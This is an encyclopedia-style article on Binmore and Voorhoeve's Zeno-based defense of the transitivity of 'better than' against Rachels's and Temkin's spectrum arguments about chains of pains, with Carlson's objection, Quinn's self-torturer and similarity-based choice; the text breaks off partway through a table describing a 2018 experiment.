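# Binmore and Voorhoeve's defense of transitivity against spectrum arguments

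## The spectrum argument against transitivity

Ethicists and economists usually assume that "better than" is transitive, meaning that whenever one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. In the 1990s the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that it is not. They relied mainly on a chain of pains, each slightly milder but much longer than the one before. In *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (2003), Ken Binmore, an economist then at University College London, and Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued that a person could accept everything Rachels and Temkin assume about pains and still have transitive preferences.

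### Transitivity and acyclicity

The dispute is about the relation "better than, all things considered", the verdict someone reaches after weighing every respect in which one option beats another. Under transitivity, A must be better than C whenever it is better than B and B is better than C. Acyclicity is weaker and requires only that no chain of "better than" judgments leads back to its starting point. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and nobody can rank A against C, transitivity fails but there is no circle. A circle always violates transitivity too, since applying the principle all the way round would make A better than itself. The pain chains, if they work, form a circle, so they threaten both principles.

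Anyone who gives each option a numerical score and ranks the options by score satisfies both principles. Let v(A) be the score of A. If v(A) > v(B) and v(B) > v(C), then v(A) > v(C), because "greater than" is transitive among numbers. A circle would require v(A) > v(A), which is impossible. Conversely, Voorhoeve (2013) points out in *Vaulting Intuition* that nobody can assign precise values to a set of options unless the ranking of them is transitive. He adds that in a circle of three, every option is worse than some other, so a person who refuses any option worse than an available alternative cannot choose any of the three.

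Ordinary deliberation also relies on transitivity. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, imagines a buyer choosing among seven cars. She compares two, discards the worse one, compares the better one with the third, and continues until she has chosen a car after six comparisons. This method is sound only if no discarded car could be better than her final choice. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, has transitivity among its axioms, so a real counterexample would matter well beyond ethics.

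### The two chains of pains

Rachels (1998), in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than*, asks the reader to compare outcomes that each consist of one person's experience. Erik Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes the series:

| Outcome | Duration | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 100 years | slightly (or somewhat) less intense than in A |
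| C | 10,000 years | slightly less intense than in B |
| D | 1 million years | slightly less intense than in C |
| … | 100 times longer at each step | slightly less intense at each step |
| Y | 10^48 years | mild, slightly less intense than in X |
| Z | 10^50 years | slightly less intense than the mild pain in Y |

Rachels holds that each of the twenty-five steps from A to Z is a change for the worse, because a hundredfold increase in duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity. Yet he also holds that Z is better than A. He bases this judgment on the principle that pains differ in kind when they differ enormously in intensity, even though small differences of degree connect them.

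Temkin's version appeared in print first, in his 1996 article *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity*, though he had worked from drafts of Rachels's paper and credited Rachels with the original example. He compares whole lives, all of them very long. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture. Life B is similar, except that it contains four years of torture that is almost as bad. He expects most people to judge B worse. C differs from B in the same way, and so on through the series. Two lives late in the series contain nothing worse than a hangnail. In X it lasts for perhaps thousands of years, and in Y it is slightly less annoying but lasts twice as long. Y is worse than X. But Temkin cannot believe that Y is worse than A, because he would prefer a hangnail for life, however long, to two years of torture.

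Three general claims lie behind both examples.

- **Claim 1.** However intense and however long an unpleasant experience is, having it is better than having one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- **Claim 2.** Unpleasant experiences form a spectrum of distinguishable intensities, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- **Claim 3.** Very mild discomfort for any length of time is preferable to extreme pain for a significant time, such as two years of torture.

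The three claims seem to contradict transitivity. The argument starts with two years of torture, e1. By Claim 2 there is a slightly milder pain, and by Claim 1 enough of it, e2, is worse than e1. Repeating this step produces a sequence of episodes, each worse than the one before, that ends with very mild discomfort, ez. Since e1 is better than e2 and e2 is better than e3, transitivity implies that e1 is better than e3, and by the same reasoning e1 is better than every later episode, including ez. But this contradicts Claim 3, which states that ez is better than e1. Anyone who accepts the three claims must therefore give up transitivity.

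This derivation makes an easily missed assumption that the procedure eventually reaches very mild discomfort. Binmore and Voorhoeve base their charge that the argument is invalid on this assumption. In a later restatement, *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) states it as a separate premise that a finite sequence of intensities runs from torture to hangnail, with one fixed standard of "slight" for every step. He also lets the extra duration be as long as necessary. Temkin had first said "twice as long", but had allowed that doubters could substitute three, five or ten times.

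### Why the judgments are hard to give up

Temkin has put both parts of the puzzle to lecture audiences for years. He first asks whether it would be better, for you or someone you love, to suffer a given pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then describes two very long lives: one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, after which a pill erases the memory and no damage remains, and one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that well over 95 percent of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter, more intense pain in the first case and the extra monthly bite in the second. At one lecture, to about forty people, the first vote was unanimous and the second had one dissenter.

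These are a speaker's estimates from shows of hands, and the first question is not about any particular pain. Temkin thinks this supports his case, because people who answer without asking how bad the pain is or how long it lasts must be endorsing a general claim. But agreeing to a general claim is easier than checking it at each point of a scale, and Voorhoeve later questioned whether intuitions about such sequences deserve any trust.

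Still, rejecting either judgment has implications that are hard to accept. A total utilitarian can drop Claim 3 and say that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. The same reasoning then implies that enough licks of a lollipop, one per person, could outweigh an innocent person's years of agony, and that an oyster's existence, if it went on long enough, would be better than a million years of flourishing human life. Claim 1 has to fail at only one point on the scale to break the chain, but at that point a barely perceptible reduction in pain would have to outweigh any increase in its duration. Pummer sees two ways to argue for this. Either extra years eventually stop adding much to the badness of a pain, or a slight difference in intensity has unlimited power to offset duration. He finds both implausible, even though he does not oppose transitivity.

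The spectrum argument's resemblance to the old puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never makes a man bald is not enough to defeat it. In his review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Richard Kraut accepts Temkin's answer that one hair may mark the boundary between bald and not bald, but this gives nobody a reason to think that a slightly milder pain is no worse when it lasts many times longer.

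Another objection is that the time spans are absurd, since 10^50 years exceeds the age of the universe by some forty orders of magnitude. Temkin answers by spreading the suffering over more people instead of more years, so that nobody has to live longer than usual. In an example of his that Kraut retells, the first outcome is that ten people have a crushing depression almost every day. In the next, fifty people have a slightly less severe one, and so on down to a vast population whose members feel "pretty down" once a month. Each step seems to make the outcome worse, but the last outcome seems better than the first.

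### Goodness that depends on the comparison

Temkin's more ambitious contribution is an account of how all the judgments could be right together, so that the clash between them need not be a sign of confusion. He contrasts two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what is in that outcome. Each outcome could in principle be scored without looking at the alternatives, and transitivity follows by the arithmetic above. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in assessing an outcome, or their weight, can vary with the alternative it is compared to.

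He thinks people use two standards in the pain chain. They compare neighboring pains by roughly multiplying intensity by duration, but they compare the pains at the two ends by what each does to a life, and no number of mosquito bites does to a life what torture does. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) describes both standards as limited in scope, meaning that each is relevant to only some pairs of outcomes.

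Suppose that intensity in Rachels's series falls evenly from 100 in A to 1 in Z. Multiplying intensity by duration gives A a badness of 100 and B one of about 9,600, and the total keeps climbing until it reaches 10^50 in Z. Multiplication alone therefore produces a transitive ranking with Z as the worst. Ranking by intensity alone is also transitive, with A as the worst. The cycle appears only when a person switches standards, using the first to compare neighbors and something like the second to compare the two ends.

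Kraut gives a more everyday example. Baseball team A always beats B because it pitches better, B always beats C because it bats better, and C always beats A because it uses statistics more cleverly. If beating a rival makes a team the better of the two, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, without anyone having made a mistake. Two teams alone can't form such a circle, because the same standards apply in judging whether A is better than B and whether B is better than A.

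Some philosophers, including John Broome, think "better than" is transitive by virtue of its meaning. Temkin lets them use the words that way, but he is concerned with a different sense, in which "A is better than B" means that there is most reason, from an impartial standpoint, to rank A above B. He says that whether this relation is transitive depends on how value is structured, not on a definition.

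Voorhoeve accepts that goodness may well be comparative but denies that this undermines transitivity. He considers a choice between curing one young person of a fatal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. Suppose a moral view adds up people's claims to help but disregards any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing one. In pairwise comparisons, helping the billions may then be better than helping the 10,000, and helping the 10,000 better than helping the one, while helping the one is better than helping the billions. These rankings form a cycle only if helping the billions is treated as the same outcome in both comparisons. On this view, helping them when their claims count is a different outcome from helping them while someone is left to die. Listing the two separately gives a transitive ranking,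 from best to worst: helping the billions when their claims count, helping the 10,000, helping the one, and helping the billions when their claims do not count.

Temkin objects that this makes transitivity much less useful, because the options no longer stay fixed while one compares them two at a time. Voorhoeve thinks the loss is mostly one of convenience. A worse danger is that relabeling the options could remove any cycle, which would make transitivity trivially true. His safeguard is to distinguish options only by features that count as grounds for choice under the moral view itself. That seems reasonable for competing claims to help, where the view includes a principled account of when a claim counts. No such account is readily available for one person's pains, and there Voorhoeve relies on doubts about the intuitions instead.

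Toby Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that on its most plausible readings the comparative view gives a necessary but not a sufficient condition for intransitivity. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, denies that it is even necessary, arguing that transitivity can fail when values never change with context, provided they have several dimensions that do not simply add up. So Temkin has described one way a circle of betterness could be coherent, but whether the pain chain is such a circle still depends on the judgments about pain.

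For years Temkin said that the argument gave good reason to conclude that "better than" is not transitive, but he now calls those claims too strong. He now thinks he has a set of impossibility results, which show that transitivity, the trade-off between neighboring pains and the refusal to trade torture for mosquito bites are inconsistent, though giving up any of them is deeply implausible. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who drops one each time he lunges to save another. Kraut would sooner doubt that transitivity is a necessary truth than give up either judgment about trade-offs.

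### The order of the replies

In their 2003 paper, Binmore and Voorhoeve are thus answering the earlier, bolder position. They challenge one argument, about bundles of pleasant or painful experiences that vary in intensity and duration, and compare it to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. In 2005, Carlson replied that a small repair makes the argument valid again.

*Transitivity, the Sorites paradox, and similarity-based decision-making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2006) addresses a different puzzle, that of the self-torturer, which the philosopher Warren Quinn invented in 1990. The self-torturer accepts money to turn up a pain dial by steps too small to feel, and ends up in agony. Voorhoeve and Binmore also discuss a variant from a 1996 article by Carlson, in which some of the steps hurt slightly, and they trace the reasoning in that variant to a mental shortcut.

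Voorhoeve returned to the Rachels–Temkin pains on his own in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"* (2008), where he applies this diagnosis and treats the chain as a challenge to acyclicity. His 2013 critical notice of Temkin's book repeats the diagnosis for one person's pains and adds the separate answer about how to distinguish options for cases that involve many people.

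## The Zeno reply and Carlson's objection

In *Defending transitivity against Zeno’s paradox*, Binmore and Voorhoeve dispute the logic of the spectrum argument but not its judgments about pain. Claims 1, 2 and 3 refute transitivity only if no transitive ranking of pains satisfies all three. A single transitive ranking that satisfies them therefore shows that the argument is invalid, and Binmore and Voorhoeve aim to show that such preferences are possible. The ranking has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be correct or held by anyone.

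### A transitive ranking that satisfies the claims

Qizilbash (2005), in *Transitivity and Vagueness*, reports the ranking in a note. Each painful episode has a utility of

u(p, t) = −pt/(1 + t),

where p is the intensity of the pain and t is its duration. Utility is negative because pain is bad. Without the minus sign, pt/(1 + t) measures how bad the episode is. If t counts years, a pain of intensity 100 has a badness of 50 after one year, 66.7 after two, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine. Extra time always makes a pain worse, but its badness never quite reaches its intensity.

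The ranking is transitive because every episode gets a number. The ranking satisfies Claim 2 because p can take any positive value, so pains form a continuous spectrum. To check Claim 3, let torture have an intensity of 100 and a hangnail an intensity of 1. Two years of torture then has a badness of 66.7, while the hangnail's badness stays below 1 however long it lasts.

Claim 1 takes more work. Start with a pain of intensity p and duration t, and reduce the intensity by a small amount ε. As the milder pain gets longer, its badness comes as close as one likes to p − ε without reaching it. Enough extra time can therefore make the milder pain worse than the original exactly when

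p − ε > pt/(1 + t), which simplifies to ε < p/(1 + t).

The quantity p/(1 + t) is always positive, so for every pain some reduction is small enough. For two years of torture, the limit is 33.3 points. A reduction to 84 is well within that limit, and a pain of 84 becomes worse than the two years of torture once it lasts about 3.9 years.

But the limit depends on duration as well as intensity, and the limit on the next reduction shrinks as the pain gets longer. At intensity 100, it is 33.3 points after two years, about 1 point after a century and about a tenth of a point after a thousand years.

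### Achilles and the tortoise

The sequence below illustrates the effect. The numbers are not Binmore and Voorhoeve's own.

| Duration (years) | Intensity | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 66.67 |
| 4 | 84 | 67.20 |
| 8 | 76 | 67.56 |
| 16 | 72 | 67.76 |
| 32 | 70 | 67.88 |
| 64 | 69 | 67.94 |

Each episode is milder than the one before, lasts twice as long and is worse. The sequence can continue forever, with reductions of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, then half a point, a quarter and so on. Their total never reaches 32 points, so the intensity stays above 68. The badness is 68 − 4/(t + 1), which keeps rising but never reaches 68. A person could agree at every step that things had become worse, and the intensity would never fall to two-thirds that of torture.

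Other sequences that start with two years of torture can't get much lower. If every step makes things worse, badness never falls below the initial 66.7. Intensity is always greater than badness, so it stays above 66.7 too. No such sequence reaches a hangnail, so Claim 3 never conflicts with transitivity.

In Zeno's paradox, Achilles gives a tortoise a head start. Suppose the head start is 100 meters and Achilles runs ten times as fast as the tortoise. While he covers the 100 meters, the tortoise moves 10 meters ahead. While he covers those, it moves one more, and so on. Zeno concludes that Achilles never catches up, because there is always another stage. But the infinitely many stages together cover only about the first 111 meters of the race, and Achilles draws level at the end of that distance.

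The list of pains likewise has no end, yet it covers only the part of the scale above 68. Zeno concluded that Achilles could not reach a point that he does reach. If Binmore and Voorhoeve are right, Rachels and Temkin made the opposite mistake by assuming that a chain that always has a further step down must reach the bottom. Both inferences fail because infinitely many steps can add up to a finite distance.

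The table is even closer to Zeno's Dichotomy, in which a runner covers half the distance to a goal, then half of what remains, and so on. Each step in the table likewise covers half the remaining distance to 68. According to *Space, Time, and Motion*, this paradox has nearly the same force as the Achilles, except that the goal stands still.

### Fixed and variable steps

Carlson agrees that Binmore and Voorhoeve have found a flaw, but he considers it merely technical. He traces it to an ambiguity between two readings of Claim 1.

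- **Variable-step reading.** For any pain, there is a small reduction in intensity such that the milder pain is worse if it lasts long enough. The size of the reduction may depend on the pain one starts from.
- **Fixed-step reading.** There is one small reduction in intensity that works in this way for every pain, whatever its intensity and duration.

The two readings differ only in the order of "for any" and "there is", but that order can affect whether a claim is true. For example, it is true that everyone has a mother but false that someone is everyone's mother.

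Carlson accepts that the argument fails on the variable-step reading and gives his own example of a sequence that never reaches its endpoint. Let x be the intensity of extreme pain and y that of very mild discomfort, and suppose the levels between them are y + x/2, y + x/3, y + x/4 and so on. If x is 100 and y is 1, these levels are 51, 34.3, 26, 21 and so on, always above 1. This example is weaker than Binmore and Voorhoeve's because the intensity falls below 2 after about a hundred terms, and such a pain is presumably a very mild discomfort as well. If so, the chain does reach very mild discomfort, and the contradiction with Claim 3 returns. Binmore and Voorhoeve's function avoids this problem because its chain stays far from the mild end.

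On the fixed-step reading, the argument is valid. If the same reduction works everywhere on the scale, the number of steps is roughly the length of the scale divided by the size of the step. Going from 100 to 1 takes 99 steps of one point, or 990 steps of a tenth of a point. Smaller steps make the chain longer, but it is still finite. Every step is for the worse, so transitivity conflicts with Claim 3.

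Every transitive ranking that satisfies Claim 3 must therefore violate the fixed-step reading. On Binmore and Voorhoeve's function, for example, a pain of 100 that lasts 99 years has a badness of 99, while a pain of 99 stays below 99 however long it lasts. It would then be better to suffer at 99 forever than at 100 for 99 years. Few people who find Claim 1 attractive would accept that, which suggests that they have something stronger than the variable-step reading in mind.

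Carlson grants that the fixed-step reading is logically stronger, but he finds it equally plausible. He also sees slight evidence that Temkin intended it, since Temkin describes the pains in his series as decreasing "slowly, but steadily".

Binmore and Voorhoeve would gain little by objecting that a one-point reduction is slight at 100 but halves a pain of 2, so that no single size counts as slight everywhere. Every step can be made small enough to be slight at the mild end, though this makes the chain longer. Alternatively, the steps can vary in size. If each pain is 4 percent less intense than the one before, 113 steps lead from 100 to below 1.

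Variation in the acceptable reductions therefore blocks the argument only if the reductions shrink so quickly that they never add up to the length of the scale. They do in the 2003 function, because additional years of agony eventually add almost nothing to its badness. That is a substantive view about pain, and one of the two ways of breaking the chain that Pummer found implausible.

### Whether pain comes in discrete levels

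Carlson also objects that, even on the variable-step reading, an endless sequence of ever smaller reductions requires infinitely many distinguishable intensities between torture and a hangnail. He doubts that people can discriminate that finely. If there are only finitely many levels, each step goes down by at least one, so the chain must end at the bottom.

Suppose that intensities come only in whole numbers. The sequence in the table can continue from 69 to 68, because a pain of 68 is worse than 64 years at 69 if it lasts more than 1,104 years. But no duration makes a pain of 67 worse than that pain of 68, because the badness of a pain of 67 stays below 67. The function therefore no longer satisfies Claim 1 on either reading. No other transitive ranking could satisfy all three claims either, since at most 99 steps separate 100 from 1.

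Qizilbash adds that Temkin had discrete levels in mind. If so, a function on a continuous scale of intensity describes a different spectrum from the one in the argument. The word "distinguishable" in Claim 2 also fits this reading, although a mathematician could call any two different intensities distinguishable.

In their 2006 paper, Voorhoeve and Binmore use an idea for another purpose that could also serve as a reply. They describe each setting of a pain dial by the probabilities of feeling various levels of discomfort. At one setting a person might have an 82 percent chance of no discomfort and an 18 percent chance of slight discomfort, and at the next setting 81 and 19 percent. Two settings count as indistinguishable only if these probabilities are identical. The probabilities can vary continuously even if a person can feel only a few levels of discomfort, so someone with limited powers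 of discrimination could still face infinitely many distinguishable settings.

This would weaken Carlson's point about human discrimination if a slightly higher chance of discomfort can stand in for a slightly more intense pain. It would not affect the fixed-step reading, which makes the argument valid on a continuous scale too.

### The function applied to Rachels's series

Rachels's 1998 example is harder to answer than the general claims because it is a finite list. Carlson points out that Rachels did not explicitly rely on general principles like Claims 1 to 3 in his 1998 article. Rachels introduced them in 2001, while indicating that the argument was the same. A reader can therefore judge each of the twenty-five steps in the example without having to interpret "a little less intense".

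Suppose that intensity in his series falls from 100 by 4 points at every step, except for a last step of 3 points that leaves Z at 1. Binmore and Voorhoeve's function then gives these values for the first four outcomes:

| Outcome | Duration (years) | Intensity | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 50.00 |
| B | 100 | 96 | 95.05 |
| C | 10,000 | 92 | 91.99 |
| D | 1 million | 88 | 88.00 |

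Under the function, B is worse than A, as Rachels holds, but each outcome from C onward is better than the one before it. The function therefore contradicts twenty-four of his twenty-five judgments about neighboring outcomes. After a century at 96, extra time outweighs a reduction only if the reduction is smaller than 0.95 points, and Rachels's next step is 4 points.

This is partly because duration increases a hundredfold at each step. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, uses a version in which duration only doubles at each step, from one year in A to about 34 million years in Z. With the same intensities, badness rises from 50 in A to 79.1 in E (16 years at intensity 84) and then falls, so the function now fits four of the twenty-five judgments.

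Other transitive rankings fit many more. One ranks any pain above 50 as worse than any pain at or below 50, however long each lasts, and within each group measures badness as intensity multiplied by duration. This ranking satisfies Claim 3 and the variable-step reading of Claim 1, because a person who starts above 50 can always choose a reduction small enough to stay above it. It also fits all of Rachels's steps except the one from M to N, where intensity drops from 52 to 48. Its drawback is that it makes a moment at 51 worse than an eternity at 50.

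No transitive ranking can fit all twenty-five steps and the judgment that Z is better than A. Choosing a different function can only change which judgments fail and how many. This seriously limits the 2003 defense, since the fact that a transitive ranking fits the general claims gives no reason to think that any particular comparison in Rachels's list is mistaken. A defender of transitivity still has to say which comparison to reject and why.

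Binmore and Voorhoeve are still right that claims 1, 2 and 3, as loosely stated, do not entail that "better than" is intransitive. Someone who wants to argue for intransitivity from general principles has to add that one size of step works throughout the spectrum, that there are finitely many levels of pain, or that some other finite chain connects the two ends.

Temkin had already written in 1996, in a passage Carlson quotes, that even if one of the general claims is questionable, he finds it compelling that some sequence of the required kind exists. Carlson notes that this appeal is stronger if someone can give a plausible example, as Rachels and Temkin believe they have. The Zeno objection does not apply to the argument in Temkin's 2012 book, which includes the missing assumption as a premise. In the wording that Handfield reproduces in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*,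 one can move from torture to a mosquito bite "in a finite series of steps".

Handfield also offers a concrete series of twelve experiences, from a month of excruciating torture through milder torture, food poisoning, bad flu, migraine, a sprained ankle and a bee sting to a mosquito bite. He still thinks the claim about neighbors is the weakest premise, because it requires all eleven comparisons between neighbors to be right, whereas the judgment about torture and the mosquito bite concerns a single pair with a stark contrast. Temkin concedes that the claim about neighbors may fail for some small differences in intensity, but he believes at least one spectrum avoids such differences.

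Using a more uniform kind of pain might make the neighbor comparisons easier to trust. Handfield argues that it would also weaken our certainty about the comparison between the two ends, which is convincing largely because torture and a mosquito bite are so different.

Carlson does not conclude that betterness is intransitive. He leaves open whether some version of the argument is sound and mentions two counterarguments he gave in 2003, which he calls far from conclusive.

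### The defense after Carlson

In their 2006 paper, Voorhoeve and Binmore thank Carlson for comments but neither cite their 2003 article nor return to the Zeno objection. Voorhoeve discussed the pain chains again in a 2007 working paper, *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity*, where he argued that the judgments themselves are suspect. That defense does not depend on the argument being invalid, so Carlson's repair does not undermine it.

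Voorhoeve's 2013 critical notice lists Carlson's reply among contributions to the debate without discussing it, but one of its arguments bears on the fixed-step reading. Voorhoeve argues that people can have even moderate confidence in their judgments only if the episodes are not much longer than a normal life, partly because a person who lived for thousands of years might change so much that their later suffering would no longer be an object of self-interested concern. A chain of tiny equal steps is finite, but if each pain must last much longer than the one before, the durations soon exceed a normal lifetime.

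Temkin thinks a short chain may be possible. A man of 5 feet 2 inches is very short and one of 6 feet 4 inches is very tall, yet seven small two-inch steps connect them. If seven small steps also led from torture to a mosquito bite, and the duration doubled at each step, the chain would run from one year of torture to 128 years of the bite. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin gives no support for the analogy with height.

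On a scale from 100 to 1, seven equal steps would be about 14 points each. Under the 2003 function, the first two steps make things worse, but the third, from four years at about 72 to eight years at about 58, makes them better. That verdict is much easier to accept than a preference for 99 forever over 100 for 99 years, because the reduction in pain is no longer slight. Defenders of a chain that has to fit within a lifetime must therefore show that every comparison between neighbors is still convincing when the steps are this large. The lifetime limit does not apply to Temkin's chains that spread the suffering over more people instead of more years.

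## The self-torturer and the charge of bias

Quinn's self-torturer trades pain against money instead of duration. The case reverses the pattern of the pain chains, since every step seems to be an improvement, yet the last position is far worse than the first. In their 2006 paper, Voorhoeve and Binmore try to find the mistake in the self-torturer's reasoning.

### Quinn's dial

Voorhoeve and Binmore call the self-torturer Alice. She wears a portable device that gives her a continuous electric shock, controlled by a dial with 1,001 notches, numbered 0 to 1,000. She may first try out the settings for as long as she likes, and she finds that she can tell distant notches apart but feels no difference between neighbors. After that, she may turn the dial up one notch each week and receive $10,000 each time, but she can never turn it back. After a little over 19 years, she could have $10 million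 and be in such severe pain that she would return all the money to get back to notch 0.

Quinn thought Alice's preferences were intransitive but entirely natural. She prefers each notch to the one before, because it feels the same and pays more, yet she prefers notch 0 to notch 1,000. He also believed the standard theory of rational choice implies that she should keep turning. Voorhoeve and Binmore disagree, because a theory that counts intransitive preferences as irrational implies that she should reconsider them. They still have to explain which preferences she should change, and why.

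They first answer that the case is impossible as Quinn describes it. Suppose Alice records how often each notch causes "no discomfort", "mild pain", "great pain" and so on, and counts two notches as feeling the same only if these frequencies are identical. If every notch felt the same as the one before it, all the notches would have the same frequencies, and notch 1,000 would be as painless as notch 0. Since notch 1,000 is agony, at least one step must change the frequencies, however small the increases in current.

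Alice does not need unlimited powers of discrimination for this. Even a meter that shows only whole kilovolts must at some point change its reading from 0 to 1 if someone keeps raising the voltage by tiny amounts.

Neighboring notches can still seem identical when Alice compares them only with each other. Suppose that notch 750, felt directly after notch 0, causes "great pain" in 51 percent of trials and "very great pain" in the other 49 percent, and that the figures are reversed for notch 751. If she only switches back and forth between the two, each might produce both sensations equally often, and she would notice no difference. Her memory could also mislead her by making the earlier sensation seem like the present one.

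Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), defend the self-torturer's preferences but accept part of this answer. They agree that the case Quinn wanted, in which even comparisons with other settings could not reveal a difference between neighbors, is logically impossible. But they doubt that the frequencies matter to Alice. She may care only about how she feels now, and the words she would use on other occasions do not create a difference she can feel now. They add that the puzzle does not need imperceptible steps, because it seems just as reasonable to accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum.

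### Decisions by similarity

Carlson had already revised the case in this way. His self-torturer admits that some steps slightly increase her expected discomfort, but reasons that $10,000 is a great benefit and easily worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore identify this as similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. For options that differ in two respects, such as pain and money, Rubinstein describes three stages:

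1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. Otherwise, look for similarities. If the options are similar in one respect only, ignore that respect and choose the option that is better in the other.
3. If neither stage settles the choice, use some other criterion.

An example adapted from Tversky shows how this can lead to circular preferences. An employer scores three job applicants for intelligence and experience, and treats two scores as similar if they differ by at most one unit.

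| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

Applicants x and y are similar in intelligence but not in experience, so the employer prefers x, who is more experienced. She prefers y to z for the same reason. But x and z are not similar in either respect, so she goes on to the third stage. If her criterion there is intelligence, she prefers z to x, so her preferences form a cycle.

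An employer who gave each quality a fixed weight could not have circular preferences. If a unit of intelligence is worth w units of experience, the applicants' totals are 2w + 6, 3w + 4 and 4w + 2. Each total differs from the one before by w − 2, so x is best when w is less than 2 and z is best when w is greater than 2. The circle arises because the employer ignores intelligence when comparing neighbors but considers only intelligence when comparing x and z.

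Alice does much the same with pain. Adjacent notches are similar in pain but not in money, so she takes the extra $10,000 without asking whether it is worth the added discomfort. Notches 0 and 1,000 are dissimilar in both, and when she compares them she chooses on the basis of the pain she ignored at each step. At high notches, $9.91 million may also look similar to $9.9 million, but larger payments would fix that.

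Tversky produced such cycles in experiments. He arranged options in a sequence so that neighbors differed very little in the most important respect but considerably in another. With gambles, for example, he showed the chances of winning as colored areas of a circle and the prizes as exact sums. About a third of his subjects gave less weight to features on which the options were similar, and these people were prone to intransitive choices. When Tversky pointed out the inconsistency, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

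Voorhoeve and Binmore do not think the shortcut is always irrational. It saves effort by comparing pain only with pain and money only with money, and most situations are not designed to exploit its weakness. Alice's situation is, so she should use a more reliable method if she can do so with reasonable effort.

### Valuing each notch from a distance

Binmore and Voorhoeve suggest comparing each notch with a distant baseline instead of with its neighbors. For each notch, Alice asks how much money she would have to receive at notch 0 to be indifferent between staying there and moving to that notch. She considers the notches in an order that keeps each one far from the one before, so that similarity does not influence her.

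Suppose the self-torturer would be indifferent between receiving $60,000 to stay at notch 0 and moving to notch 11, where she would have $110,000 and some risk of slight discomfort. Suppose also that she would pay up to $50,000 to avoid notch 749, where she would have $7.49 million and great or very great pain. Notch 11 then scores 60,000 and notch 749 scores −50,000. The best notch is the one with the highest score. For notches close to 0, she uses a different baseline.

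Giving every notch a score guarantees a transitive ranking but not sensible scores, so Alice needs to cross-check them. She can compare notches 11 and 749 directly, or repeat the exercise from notch 1,000. There she might value a move to notch 11 as much as another $2 million, and a move to notch 749 as much as another $500,000, which gives the same order. If the results conflict, she asks which judgments she trusts more, revises the others and checks again. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare this to how the statistician Leonard Savage responded when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his choices between some gambles violated his own theory. Savage still felt drawn to those choices, but he changed them after seeing the gambles presented differently.

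Any transitive ranking that places notch 0 above notch 1,000 must rank at least one notch below the one before it. At that step, Alice should refuse $10,000 to avoid a slight increase in expected pain. The diagnosis explains why the offer might look better than it is, but it may not convince someone who has thought about the offer and still finds it a good bargain.

### From the dial to the pain chains

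In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* (2008), Voorhoeve applies this diagnosis to the pain episodes in Rachels's and Temkin's spectrum arguments. As he restates the argument in 2013, neighboring episodes are similar in intensity but clearly differ in duration, so people focus on duration and tend to give too little weight to intensity.

The first and last episodes differ greatly in both intensity and duration, so he needs a further finding to explain why intensity outweighs duration there. Studies suggest that people give duration surprisingly little weight when nothing draws their attention to it. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes a study in which subjects judged episodes of another person's discomfort from ratings supposedly made every five minutes. The worst and final ratings together accounted for 94 percent of the variance in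 the subjects' judgments, and adding duration explained only 3 percent more.

Duration would then count heavily in comparisons between neighbors and lightly in the comparison between the two ends, and a cycle requires such a change in weight. Temkin also thinks that the weights change, but he thinks they do so because different standards really are relevant to different comparisons. Ratings at five-minute intervals are also very different from a choice between years of torture and a lifetime of mosquito bites, and giving little weight to duration may be a mistake in the first case but quite reasonable in the second.

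Temkin replies that if Voorhoeve really believed this diagnosis, he would have to reject at least one judgment comparing adjacent cases in the spectrum. Temkin asks whether Voorhoeve, given a real choice, would take a pain of −596 for four years over a pain of −597 for two.

Voorhoeve answers that a chain built from such steps would last longer than the age of the universe, whereas he limits such examples to roughly a normal lifespan. He takes −597 to be a very intense pain and numbers just below 0 to be very mild ones. If each step eases the pain by one point and doubles its duration, the duration exceeds the age of the universe after 33 steps, when the pain has eased only to −564. A chain that ends at about 128 years allows only six doublings, so each step would have to ease the pain by about 100 points. For at least one pair, people who prefer the shorter pain could then conceivably be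 giving too little weight to the difference in intensity.

This does not show that anyone should choose four years at −596. Voorhoeve claims only that at least one judgment is suspect, and it could be the one about the two ends rather than one about neighbors. This makes his position easier to defend, but less helpful for deciding which judgment to give up.

### An experiment on saving people from harm

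In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018) tested whether people use the similarity shortcut in moral choices. Their experiment was about saving different groups of people from harm, not sequences of pains, so it bears only indirectly on the spectrum argument.

The 82 participants, nearly three-quarters of them students, chose which of two groups the British National Health Service should treat. Everyone in the groups was in their mid-thirties and had fallen from perfect health, which scores 1 on a scale where death scores 0. Treatment would restore them to 1. Each participant made 16 choices three times. The researchers excluded three people who repeatedly failed a basic test of comprehension. Five of the options were as follows:

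| Option | Health if untreated | Gain per person | People treated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
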